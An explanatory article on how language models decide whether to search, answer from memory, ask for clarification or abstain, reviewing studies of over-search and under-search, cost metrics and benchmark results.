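# When a language model should look something up instead of answering from memory

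## What is a model choosing between when it answers, searches, asks or declines?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and most of what it can state about the world comes from the text its developers trained it on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many can also search the web and use the results in a reply. For each question, the model can then either search or answer from memory. A search takes time and money and does not always improve the answer, while an answer from memory may be out of date or wrong.

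A model should answer "How many days are there in a leap year?" directly, because the fact is common and does not change. It should search when asked "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?", because no training text contains tomorrow's forecast. If a user asks "How long should I roast it?", the model should ask what the food is and how much it weighs, because only the user knows. It should decline to answer "Which numbers will win next week's lottery?" Researchers call this abstention, which means deliberately giving no direct answer, for example by saying that the answer is unknown.

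Models ask or decline when information is missing. *PassiveQA* (2026), a framework for training models to answer, ask or abstain, separates the two cases by whether the missing information is recoverable. If nothing is missing, the model should answer. If some of what the question requires is missing but recoverable, such as the weight of a joint of meat the user wants to roast, it should ask. If nearly everything is missing, or the gap cannot be filled, as with future lottery numbers, it should abstain.

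The right action also depends on which questions the model can answer. One of the prompts in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tells a model to answer an ambiguous question unless it could reliably give a different answer under another reading. If it couldn't, asking which reading the user meant would not improve the answer, though it might keep the user from taking an answer to one reading as an answer to the other. Neither scheme includes search. A model with a search tool could look up the answer to the other reading, so it matters again which one the user meant.

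### What a model knows without looking

Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what a model can state from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without reading outside text. Retrieved text is the passages or web pages that a search adds to the model's input. Answering from memory requires no extra step, though memory doesn't change after training ends. Retrieved text can be as recent as this morning, but it can be irrelevant or false.

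Every model has a knowledge cut-off, the date when its knowledge ends. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the "reliable" cut-off as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1 that is June 2026, about two months before the model's release on September 1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cut-off of April 30, 2026. The reliable date can also fall well before the date of the last training text. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 it is February 2025, but the training data run to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* This is probably because people keep writing about events for months afterwards, so the training data contain less about the most recent ones.

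Developers can fill a gap in a model's knowledge by writing recent facts into its input. For example, the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, state that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on June 12, 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1. They also state that Claude has no other source for these events and that it checks for newer information when it can search.

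A model's memory also has gaps from before the cut-off, mostly where facts are rare. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model produces with apparent confidence. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that has completed only its first stage of training will hallucinate at a rate at least as high as the share of training facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, such a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

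### From systems that always search to agents that choose

Classical search engines return a ranked list of documents, which the user then has to read. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which dates from 2020, the system runs a search on the user's question and puts the passages it finds into the input of a language model, which writes an answer from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version as a single pass that retrieves once and answers once. It cannot rephrase a query that returned poor results, and irrelevant passages can spoil the answer. It also does not check whether the question needs a search.

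Two systems from 2023 moved that choice into the model. Toolformer learned when to call tools, such as a calculator or a Wikipedia search, from text in which a model had inserted the calls itself, so it needed no further human labelling. Self-RAG learned to include special markers in its text. It uses one to request new evidence and others to grade whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports what the model has written. Both systems learned by imitating examples. From 2025 many developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a question, searching as it goes, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Search-R1 (2025), an early system of this type, rewards only a correct final answer.

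This work has produced the search agent, a model that issues search queries, reads the results and repeatedly decides whether to search again or answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys the most elaborate versions, called deep research systems. These plan an investigation over the open web and the user's own files, revise the plan as evidence comes in, and finish with a short answer or a report with citations.

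Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *From Search to Decision* that retrieval is no longer necessarily a fixed first step. They distinguish between recognising uncertainty, deciding to retrieve, and estimating whether retrieval is worthwhile. A model can be good at recognising its own uncertainty and still make poor decisions about when to search.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and declining scores 0. A search costs c points whatever comes of it. Let p be the chance that the model is right from memory and r the chance that it is right after searching. The expected scores are then:

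- Direct answer: p − (1 − p)L, which is the same as p(1 + L) − L
- Search, then answer: r(1 + L) − L − c
- Decline: 0

A search scores (r − p)(1 + L) − c more than a direct answer, so it beats a direct answer when (r − p)(1 + L) is greater than c. A direct answer beats declining when p is greater than L/(1 + L), and a search beats declining when r is greater than (L + c)/(1 + L).

Suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good (L = 3), and searching subtracts a tenth of the value of a right answer (c = 0.1). The model should then answer from memory only if it has better than a 75% chance of being right. It should search instead of answering directly only if searching raises that chance by more than 2.5 percentage points.

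| Situation | p | r | Direct answer | Search | Decline | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory is good, search adds little | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 | Answer |
| Memory is weak, search helps a lot | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | Search |
| Memory is weak, no search tool | 0.60 | none | −0.60 | none | 0 | Decline |
| Memory is weak, search adds little | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.60 | −0.62 | 0 | Decline |
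| Question has no answer | 0 | 0 | −3.00 | −3.10 | 0 | Decline |

The rule is an illustration, but each half of it closely resembles published work. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests of language models should include an instruction to answer only above a stated confidence t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, the value of L used here (the paper prints 2, evidently an error). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same threshold rule but scales the scores differently. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and abstaining earns nothing.

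In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) represent the choice between memory and search by reducing the reward for a right answer by a discount factor whenever the model retrieves. If p is the model's chance of being right from memory and r is its chance after retrieval, it should retrieve when r times the discount is at least p. With a discount of 0.9 and p = 0.6, it should retrieve once r reaches about 0.67. This version has no penalty for errors and no option to decline, so the model answers even when it has only a 10% chance of being right.

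The larger L is, the less a search has to improve the chance of a right answer to be worth making. At c = 0.1, a search has to add 10 percentage points if mistakes carry no penalty (L = 0), but only one point if L = 9. Setting L to zero also removes any reason to decline, and most tests of language models do this. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They note that search does not solve the problem, because such grading still rewards guessing when a search finds no clear answer.

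### Why low confidence is not enough

Being unsure is not enough reason for a model to search. Three rows of the table have p = 0.6, but searching is the best action in only one of them. The decision depends on the difference between r and p, which can be large when p is low but isn't always. For the lottery question the difference is zero, however uncertain the model is. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) follow the same logic. A model abstains properly on an unanswerable question only if it stops searching and says that the question cannot be answered.

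In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) measured the difference directly. They saved a search agent's state partway through a task, then continued from that state several times, either telling the agent to answer from what it already had or allowing it to search first. They call the gap in expected reward between the two the value of search. When asked for Leonard Nathan's birthplace, the agent was right in one of four runs without searching and in all four with searching. Four runs give only rough estimates, but they put p near 0.25 and r near 1 for this question, which makes searching an easy choice.

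Most questions benefited much less from searching. Letting the agent search raised its success rate on 400 test questions from 69.38% to 73.56%, but increased the average amount of text it processed more than sixfold. On a larger set of 1,632 questions, the average gain was 5.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points, as searching helped a lot on some questions and hurt on others. Forecasts built from earlier runs explained less than 2% of that variation, though they were noticeably better at predicting whether the agent would succeed at all. A question about tomorrow's weather obviously calls for a search, but the questions in this set rely on facts from Wikipedia, some well known and some obscure, and their wording doesn't show which are which.

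Searching can also make an answer worse, in which case r is lower than p. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, split the decision into need (whether the model can manage without the tool), utility (how much the tool changes the result) and affordability (whether the change is worth the resources it takes). They had models describe 500 people, places and things drawn from real chat logs, first without a web search and then with one. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 150 of the descriptions were highly accurate without a search, and 32% of those got worse with one. Of the other 350, where the model needed help, only 44% improved.

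The gains and losses from searching can nearly cancel out. On the same task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with no searches and 0.86 when it searched every time. It would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only when searching turned out to help. No real system could reach that figure, because it depends on seeing both results before choosing. Part of the margin must also be luck, since results vary between attempts and the figure takes the better of two. Still, it suggests that for a strong model, much of the benefit of a search tool comes from choosing when to use it.

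The rule assumes that the model must answer once it has searched, although it could still decline. Suppose that a search has a 30% chance of finding a page that settles the question, and that otherwise the model has to guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Then r is 0.65, and with L = 3 and c = 0.1, searching and always answering scores −0.50. A model that answers only when it finds the page, and otherwise declines, scores 0.20. A search that will probably fail can therefore be worth trying, provided that the model declines when it does fail. A search agent also faces the choice again after each result, and p is then its chance of being right given everything it has read so far.

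A model can weigh asking the user in the same way as searching. The user may supply the missing information, but asking takes the user's time and patience. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), which models when people ask clarifying questions, likewise treats asking as a balance between uncertainty and cost. A model can also combine these actions. If a user requests "the bank's opening hours", the model may need to ask which branch and then search.

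The harder problem is that a model does not know the values of L, p and r. The harm from a mistake differs between a pub quiz and a drug dose, and Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harms, which vary with the problem, the application and the user. A scoring rule can reward a model for declining when its chance of being right is below a threshold, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, the rule does not ensure that the model knows that chance. Estimating r is harder still, because p depends only on the model and the question, whereas r also depends on what the search engine will return, how well the model will use it, and whether somebody has planted false pages.

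## What does it cost to search too much or too little?

A model can only estimate the values in the decision rule, so it will sometimes over-search, which means searching when the search cannot improve the answer, and sometimes under-search, which means answering without a search it needed to get the answer right. Over-search wastes money and time, and it can replace a correct "nobody knows" with a confident falsehood. It also exposes the model to planted pages that could mislead it, and in mathematics needless tool calls can lower accuracy.

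### How one study measured over-search

Researchers at Apple and Duke University first posted *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* in January 2026. The conference version, by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), followed in March. They built a test called OverSearchQA from 1,188 questions, half of which have an answer. The 594 unanswerable questions are of three kinds:

- **Answer unknown** (146 questions): the question is about the future or an unsolved problem, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
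- **False premise** (192): the question assumes something untrue, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- **Underspecified context** (256): the question leaves out something the model needs, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

For each kind of unanswerable question, the researchers chose an equal number of answerable questions with similar meaning and length, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. Without this matching, a model might search more on the unanswerable questions just because they were longer or about stranger topics.

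Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions with and without a search tool. They ranged from the small Llama-3.2-3B and Hermes3-3B to much larger models such as Kimi-K2. In the main test, a model could search up to ten times per question, and each search returned three 100-word passages from an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one of the nine, graded the responses. Answer accuracy is the share of answerable questions that a model got right. Abstention accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions on which it properly withheld a direct answer, including by asking what the user meant or correcting a false premise.

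The study's measure of cost is Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), where a token is a word or part of a word. The cost of a question is:

cost = g + 0.25x + 500s

Here g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads, including retrieved text, and s is the number of searches. TPC is the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses, counting a proper abstention as correct. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,000 and searches twice on every question. Each question then costs 200 for writing, 250 for reading and 1,000 for searching, or 1,450 in total. If half the model's responses count as correct, its TPC is 2,900.

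The researchers meant these weights to reflect market prices. The 0.25 matches the prices they give for GPT-4o-mini, which are $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, but the 500 is too low for that model. They put the price of 1,000 searches at $5, or half a cent each, which would buy about 8,300 tokens of GPT-4o-mini's writing. A weight of 500 would suit a model that costs $10 per million tokens written. TPC therefore makes searching look much too cheap for the cheaper models. With a weight of about 8,300, GPT-4o-mini's TPC with search would be more than 7,000 instead of 828. The formula also leaves out the time users spend waiting.

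### Does searching make models worse at declining?

On average, search raised answer accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8% (13.3 percentage points) and lowered abstention accuracy from 54.7% to 47.7% (7.0 points). The paper reports these as a 24.0% improvement and a 12.8% decline, which are relative changes. TPC doubled, from 382 to 765.

In one of the study's examples, Kimi-K2 was asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis. Without searching, it replied that Atlantis has no accepted coordinates because nobody has shown that it existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, which it called the most promising location.

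Most of the average fall in abstention comes from a single small model. Hermes3-3B dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while none of the other eight models lost more than 5.9 points and one improved slightly. Without Hermes3-3B, the average goes from 52.7% to 50.2%, a fall of 2.5 points. (The published starting average of 54.7% is also about a point too high, as the nine scores in the paper average 53.6%.) Leaving out Hermes3-3B also changes which questions suffer:

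| Kind of question | Abstention accuracy, all nine models | Without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% → 60.4% | 63.1% → 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% → 60.7% | 67.8% → 64.1% |
| Underspecified context | 27.7% → 22.0% | 27.1% → 23.2% |

On questions like the study's opening example, who will be president of the United States in 2075, the other eight models did no worse with search than without it, but they lost about four points with search on each of the other two kinds of question. However, they abstained on only about a quarter of underspecified questions even without search, so their main problem there was failing to notice that a question needed clarification.

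A fall of 2.5 points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the grading, since a human grader disagreed with GPT-4o-mini's grades on 16 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. Errors that are equally common with and without search would cancel out, but a model must stop searching to count as abstaining, and that rule can only lower the scores of models with a search tool. Seven of the eight models did get worse, so the effect is probably real, but it is much smaller than the headline suggests.

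Excluding Hermes3-3B changes the gain in answer accuracy less, leaving it at 12.6 points. If correctly declining to answer is worth as much as a right answer, search helps these eight models unless more than about five-sixths of the questions have no answer. That threshold would be lower if a false answer did more harm than a missing one.

The evidence of wasted effort is stronger. The test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, but the five models for which the study reports counts retrieved 1.8 to 2.5 times as many passages for the unanswerable ones. For most models, answering a question that had no answer used more resources than any other outcome.

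The researchers also took responses that a model had got right and removed its searches one at a time, starting with the last, to estimate the smallest number that would still produce a correct response. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of 70%, or about one needless search for every four questions. The estimate excludes any searches wasted on questions that the models got wrong.

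### When more searching stops helping

In another test, the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the company's own search tool and varied the maximum number of searches. Overall accuracy here is the average of answer accuracy and abstention accuracy:

| Maximum searches | Overall accuracy | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

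Most of the benefit came from the first search. Answer accuracy peaked at a limit of about seven searches. Abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with up to 19.

TPC is an average, so it understates how many tokens each additional correct response takes. Multiplying TPC by overall accuracy gives the average number of tokens used per question, which rises from about 414 with no searches to about 2,110 with one. That is roughly 1,700 extra tokens per question for 2.45 more correct responses per hundred questions, or about 69,000 tokens for each additional correct response. Raising the search limit from 3 to 19 added 2,600 tokens per question and slightly reduced accuracy.

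Longer reasoning also raised TPC without much benefit. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled TPC, from 517 to 1,492. Answer accuracy rose by half a point, and abstention accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. The paper concludes that more reasoning makes abstention worse, but a change this small is weak evidence. In the main test, the same model at its default effort had an abstention accuracy of 49.2%, higher than at any of the three effort levels here.

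The extreme case was o4-mini-deep-research, a version built for long investigations. It had the highest answer accuracy of the three OpenAI models the researchers compared, but its TPC was 38,900, which is 221 times the figure for GPT-4o-mini without search and 38 times that for o4-mini with search. OverSearchQA consists mostly of short factual questions, so this shows that such a system is inefficient when used for the wrong job, but not that long investigations are wasteful in general.

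Poor sources made the models search more but barely changed their accuracy. The researchers replaced Wikipedia with C5, a collection of openly licensed web pages from which they had removed all Wikipedia content. Across six models, average answer accuracy fell from 71.4% to 70.1% and abstention accuracy stayed at about 50%, but the extra searching raised TPC 3.6-fold. The live web gave the best answer accuracy, 72.3%, and the worst abstention accuracy, 46.5%. The researchers suggest that the web's mixture of claims makes it harder to recognise that a question has no answer.

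Earlier questions in a conversation also affect how a model handles the next one. The researchers put up to eight questions before the one they tested GPT-4o-mini on. The model became less likely to abstain when it should if the earlier questions were answerable, but abstained as often as before or slightly more if they were unanswerable. TPC rose with the length of the conversation in both cases, though part of the increase comes from having to reread the earlier turns.

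### Pages that report that nobody knows

People write about what they know far more often than about what nobody knows. A model that searches for an unknowable fact will therefore find plenty of related text but little indication that it should stop searching. Only 13% to 22% of the passages that five models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any reason to think the question could not be answered.

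When every passage a model retrieved gave such a reason, it abstained on 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model. When none did, it abstained on 16% to 20%.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much the passages help. Famous mysteries are more likely to have pages explaining that the answer is unknown, but models can also recognise them more easily without those pages. To test the effect directly, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write ten short articles for each question on why the information was unavailable, and added them to the Wikipedia collection. Abstention accuracy rose by only 3.6 points. The search engine may have ranked the new articles too low for the models to see them, so the experiment does not show how much they help a model that reads them.

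Changing the instructions worked better. The researchers tried three versions with six models. The first told the model that a question might be unanswerable and, if so, to reply "I don't know". The second added worked examples, and the third made the model judge whether the question was answerable before it began.

| Method | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
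| Warn that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Warning plus worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judge answerability first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add articles on missing information | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The simple warning raised abstention accuracy by 10 points, four times the drop that searching had caused among the eight models. It also cut TPC by about a quarter. Without a search tool or a warning, the same six models had averaged 59.8% on answerable questions and about 52% on unanswerable ones, so they did better on both with search and a warning than with neither. Evidently, a model that searches can still decline to answer, and a short warning can partly correct its tendency to answer anyway.

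The warning lowered answer accuracy in some models but not all. Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.5 points, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct gained half a point and improved its abstention accuracy by 16.3 points. If every correct response counts equally, including a correct abstention, the warning helps on average only when more than about 13% of questions are unanswerable. Half the questions in OverSearchQA are unanswerable, but the researchers took those from existing tests rather than real searches, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary use passes that threshold. The threshold is lower if a false answer is worse than an unnecessary "I don't know".

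### What does a missing search cost?

A model that doesn't search risks giving a stale answer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) compares two models' answers to a question about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was from the previous offseason. GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's four-year, $240 million contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers. The older model's answer is long and confident, with no sign that it is a year out of date. OpenAI doesn't say whether the older model searched, so the model may have failed to look or failed to use what it found.

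Searching an old source can also produce stale facts, although the over-searching study found little sign of this. Replacing the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered average answer accuracy by only 0.3 points, but raised TPC by 23%. The drop in accuracy was probably small because many of the answerable questions came from collections published in 2018 and 2019, and a 2018 encyclopedia would contain most of those answers.

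Test questions go out of date too. One of OverSearchQA's sample questions asks where the last World Cup was held and gives the answer as Qatar, which became wrong with the 2026 tournament in North America. The researchers also had to remove a question about when a television character died. An earlier dataset had labelled it unanswerable because the character was still alive, but a model with a search tool might find that he had since died.

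To see how many errors a search can prevent, one can compare the same model with browsing on and off. OpenAI published such figures with OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a model that is now more than a year old. The tests ask for long factual answers, and the hallucination rate measures how much of what the model writes is false. The figures for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, come from the charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

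| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore (biographies) | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing helped most where the model's memory was least reliable. It removed nearly three-quarters of the errors on FActScore, but the model made few errors on LongFact-Concepts to begin with. Weaker models had more room to improve. On FActScore, the worst of seven models without browsing had an error rate of 37.7%, and the worst of the five that OpenAI tested with browsing had a rate of 5.7%.

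The models made more errors in real conversations than in these tests, even with browsing on. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of claims from gpt-5-thinking and 9.6% of claims from gpt-5-main, the faster version, were incorrect. The chart has no matching figures with browsing off, so it does not show how many errors browsing prevented in ordinary use.

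OpenAI's 2026 publications are less useful for this comparison. On questions in fields such as medicine and law, GPT-5.3 Instant's hallucination rate was 26.8% lower than that of earlier models when using the web and 19.7% lower when relying on memory. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it was 22.5% lower with the web and 9.6% lower from memory. The new model therefore improved more with the web than without it, but these figures don't show which setting produces fewer errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, measures factual errors only on flagged conversations and does not separate browsing from memory. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists only one hallucination test, also on flagged cases.

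A model can also fail to look something up when the task requires it. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, gave GPT-4o-mini a store of entries spread over numbered pages and asked it to find particular ones. The model had to open the main table of contents, then the right section's table of contents, then the right page, and submit what it found there. Some stores held random strings, some held numbers, and some held one-sentence encyclopedia facts about English words, which would have appeared in the model's training data.

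With 200 entries, the model found the right one in 95% of trials on random strings and 100% on numbers, but in only 27% on encyclopedia facts. With 500 encyclopedia entries, it succeeded in 43% of trials. In most of the 200-entry encyclopedia trials, it never opened a page of entries. Mainen's explanation is that the model recognised the material and answered from memory instead of following the steps.

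Skipping the lookup didn't save tokens. With 500 entries, a typical encyclopedia trial used about 100,600 tokens, compared with 1,900 for numbers. In the encyclopedia trials, 22 of 30 failed with 200 entries and 17 of 30 failed with 500, and the same numbers ran out of their 100,000-token budget. So the model seems to have got stuck in a loop instead of quickly submitting a wrong answer from memory.

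Familiar content alone was not enough to cause the problem. When the same encyclopedia entries had a single table of contents, the model found the right one in 100% of trials with 200 entries and 90% with 500. When the index was split into sections, accuracy collapsed at 200 entries, the first size tested at which the model had to choose between sections, since 100 entries fill only one. The failure seems to have required both familiar material and a longer lookup. Mainen recommends using language models to build such indexes and ordinary software to follow them. The newer GPT-5.4 made no mistakes, but he tested it only on random strings, which it could not have answered from memory.

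## How is the decision to search measured, and how well do deployed assistants make it?

A search is necessary if the model would get the answer wrong without it and right with it. A chat log contains only one of those two answers, so it cannot show whether the model chose well. The need also varies between models, because one may answer a question correctly from memory when another would not.

Earlier studies mostly ignored differences between models. According to *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), they had people or a strong language model label each question as needing a tool or not, then applied the same labels to every model. The paper instead judged the need separately for each of four models, on arithmetic and factual questions. In the worst case, a model's decision about using a tool didn't match its need 54.0% of the time, slightly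 worse than a coin toss.

Researchers measure search decisions in three main ways. They sort questions in advance, run the model with and without search, or test each search step.

### Sorting questions by date or fame

The simplest method is to write some questions that should clearly need a search, such as ones about last week's news, and others that should not, such as ones about famous facts, and then count the searches in each group. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controls the sorting more tightly, using 18 task environments, each with difficulty levels meant to separate tasks that need a tool from tasks that don't.

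*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 288 questions about facts that had changed since their training, such as who currently runs a company. The latest version of the study covers tests from August 2026. The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of these questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

However, failing to search caused only some of the errors. GPT-5 mini had searched on about 55 of the 91 questions it got wrong. Kale attributes most failures after a search to badly written queries or poor sources. Counting searches would score all of these cases as successes.

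Kale also asked 783 questions about fixed facts from before the models' cut-offs. Sorted by date, none of these should need a search. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of them, and its answers to those 681 with search on and off were as follows:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong without search | 295 | 143 |

The model was right from memory on only 243 of the 681 questions where it searched. Searching corrected 295 answers and made 33 correct answers wrong. Sorting by date would count all 681 searches as needless, because it doesn't account for old facts that are too obscure for a model to remember.

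### Running the model with and without search

The table above uses a more direct method, asking the same question with search off and then on. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues added a third condition, running each model with no tool, with a tool it may use, and with a tool it must always use. This helps show whether the model chooses badly or the tool doesn't help. They also repeated their test in which models describe people, places and things, using search services from Perplexity, Brave and Tavily. The results were consistent, so the poor decisions were not peculiar to one search engine.

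Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, applied the method to newer models and to requests from real users. In September 2026 they published results for four models released between February and May, all of which received the same 1,000 prompts. The number of prompts on which a model searched ranged from 140 to 825. The researchers then reran those prompts with search turned off. Language models graded the responses for factuality on a scale up to 5:

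| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

An older model from the same company graded each model's responses, so scores are comparable only within a row. Searching raised factuality by 0.5 to 0.7 points for three of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the most, 825 times, and gained the least. Search raised its completeness score from 3.30 to 3.47 but made its responses slightly less relevant and lowered factuality by 0.12 points. That drop may mean little, because the graders came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time, but most of Claude's searches still had no clear benefit.

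The last column is harder to interpret because its high scores may have two explanations. Models may be good at judging when they don't need to search, as Amani and colleagues conclude, or the prompts may have been easier. The study did not force the models to search on these prompts, so it doesn't show whether searching would have improved the answers. GPT-5.3-chat answered 860 prompts from memory with an average factuality of 3.97, which leaves room for a search to have helped.

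The same problem affects one of Kale's conclusions. On the older facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 78.6% of the time when it didn't search, 77.7% when it searched once and 35.1% when it searched twice. Kale reads this pattern as evidence that unnecessary searches can do harm. A more likely explanation is that the model searched again when its first search failed, which happens more often on hard questions.

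Even a proper comparison can mislead if the researcher runs each condition only once. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering each question in a large set, with or without search. Searching would appear to correct a quarter of the answers and spoil another quarter, although it had no effect. Repeating the runs, as Ning and colleagues did in *SearchHorizonBench*, reduces this problem but costs more.

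Amani and colleagues also collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The assistants searched in only 2.6% (Claude) to 6.1% (ChatGPT) of exchanges, though the share has risen over time on all four platforms. Travel questions led to searches more often than health questions. Claude searched least in these logs but most in the controlled test, probably because the logs include different prompts, older models and different settings. The logs record how often people's assistants search, but they include only one answer to each prompt, so answers can't be compared.

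### Judging each search step

A search agent may search several times for one question, and only some of those searches may be useful. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested individual steps taken by Search-R1 and a similar small agent, R1-Searcher, on questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born.

Their test for over-search works as follows:

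1. Another language model, QwQ-32B, divides the record of the agent's work into steps.
2. For each step that contains a search, the researchers cut the record just before the query. The agent keeps its reasoning and everything it has read so far.
3. They add a sentence in which the agent undertakes to answer from its own knowledge, and let it continue without searching.
4. QwQ-32B compares the new answer with the one the agent gave after searching. If the two match, the step counts as over-search.

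By this test, Search-R1 could have avoided 27.7% of its search steps and R1-Searcher 20.2%. The paper describes these as steps that the agents could have answered correctly without searching, but the test only checks whether the answers from memory and after searching match. An agent that gives the same wrong answer both times therefore counts as over-searching. The test also misses searches that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, because the two answers then differ.

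For each step without a search, ChatGPT-4o wrote a reference answer, and the step counted as under-search if the agent's answer differed. R1-Searcher's answers differed on 63% of these steps and Search-R1's on 34%. These are error rates, so they probably overstate how often a search was missing. An agent can also get a step wrong by misreading a passage or reasoning badly, and ChatGPT-4o's reference answer can itself be wrong.

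A cruder check compares the number of searches with the number of facts a question requires. On the MuSiQue question set, Search-R1 made more searches than there were required facts in 51.2% of cases, and R1-Searcher did so in 10.6%. Some of the extra searches may have been sensible second attempts after a poor result.

### Confidence in a search query

*Search Wisely* tests the idea that agents search badly because they are unsure what they know. Four smaller versions of Search-R1 each wrote five responses to every question. The paper measures confidence by the lowest probability the model gave to any token in a response's search queries, and compares the accuracy of the most and least confident responses.

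In ten of the 16 comparisons (four models on four sets of questions), the more confident responses were more accurate, and in the other six they were equally accurate. Most of the differences were below 4 percentage points and the largest was 6.2, so the link between confidence and accuracy is consistent but weak. Confidence here also means how sure a model is about the wording of its query, and a model can be very sure of that wording when it has no need to search.

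The researchers used this link to build a training method called β-GRPO. It is based on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt at a question, called a rollout, relative to the model's other attempts at it. Search-R1 originally rewarded rollouts for a correct final answer. Under β-GRPO, a rollout that includes a search gets this reward only if the confidence of its queries is also above a threshold, β, which the researchers set at 0.4.

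Suppose two rollouts reach the right answer after searching. The least likely token in the queries had a probability of 0.7 in the first rollout and 0.2 in the second. The original method rewards both rollouts, while β-GRPO rewards only the first. A rollout that reaches the right answer without searching earns the full reward under either method.

A model trained from scratch this way never learned to search effectively. The researchers instead took a version of Search-R1 with 3 billion parameters and trained it further, once with each reward. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the model trained with the new reward gave exactly the right answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 30.9% for the one trained with the original reward. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave 34.1% and 33.6%, so the exact threshold made little difference.

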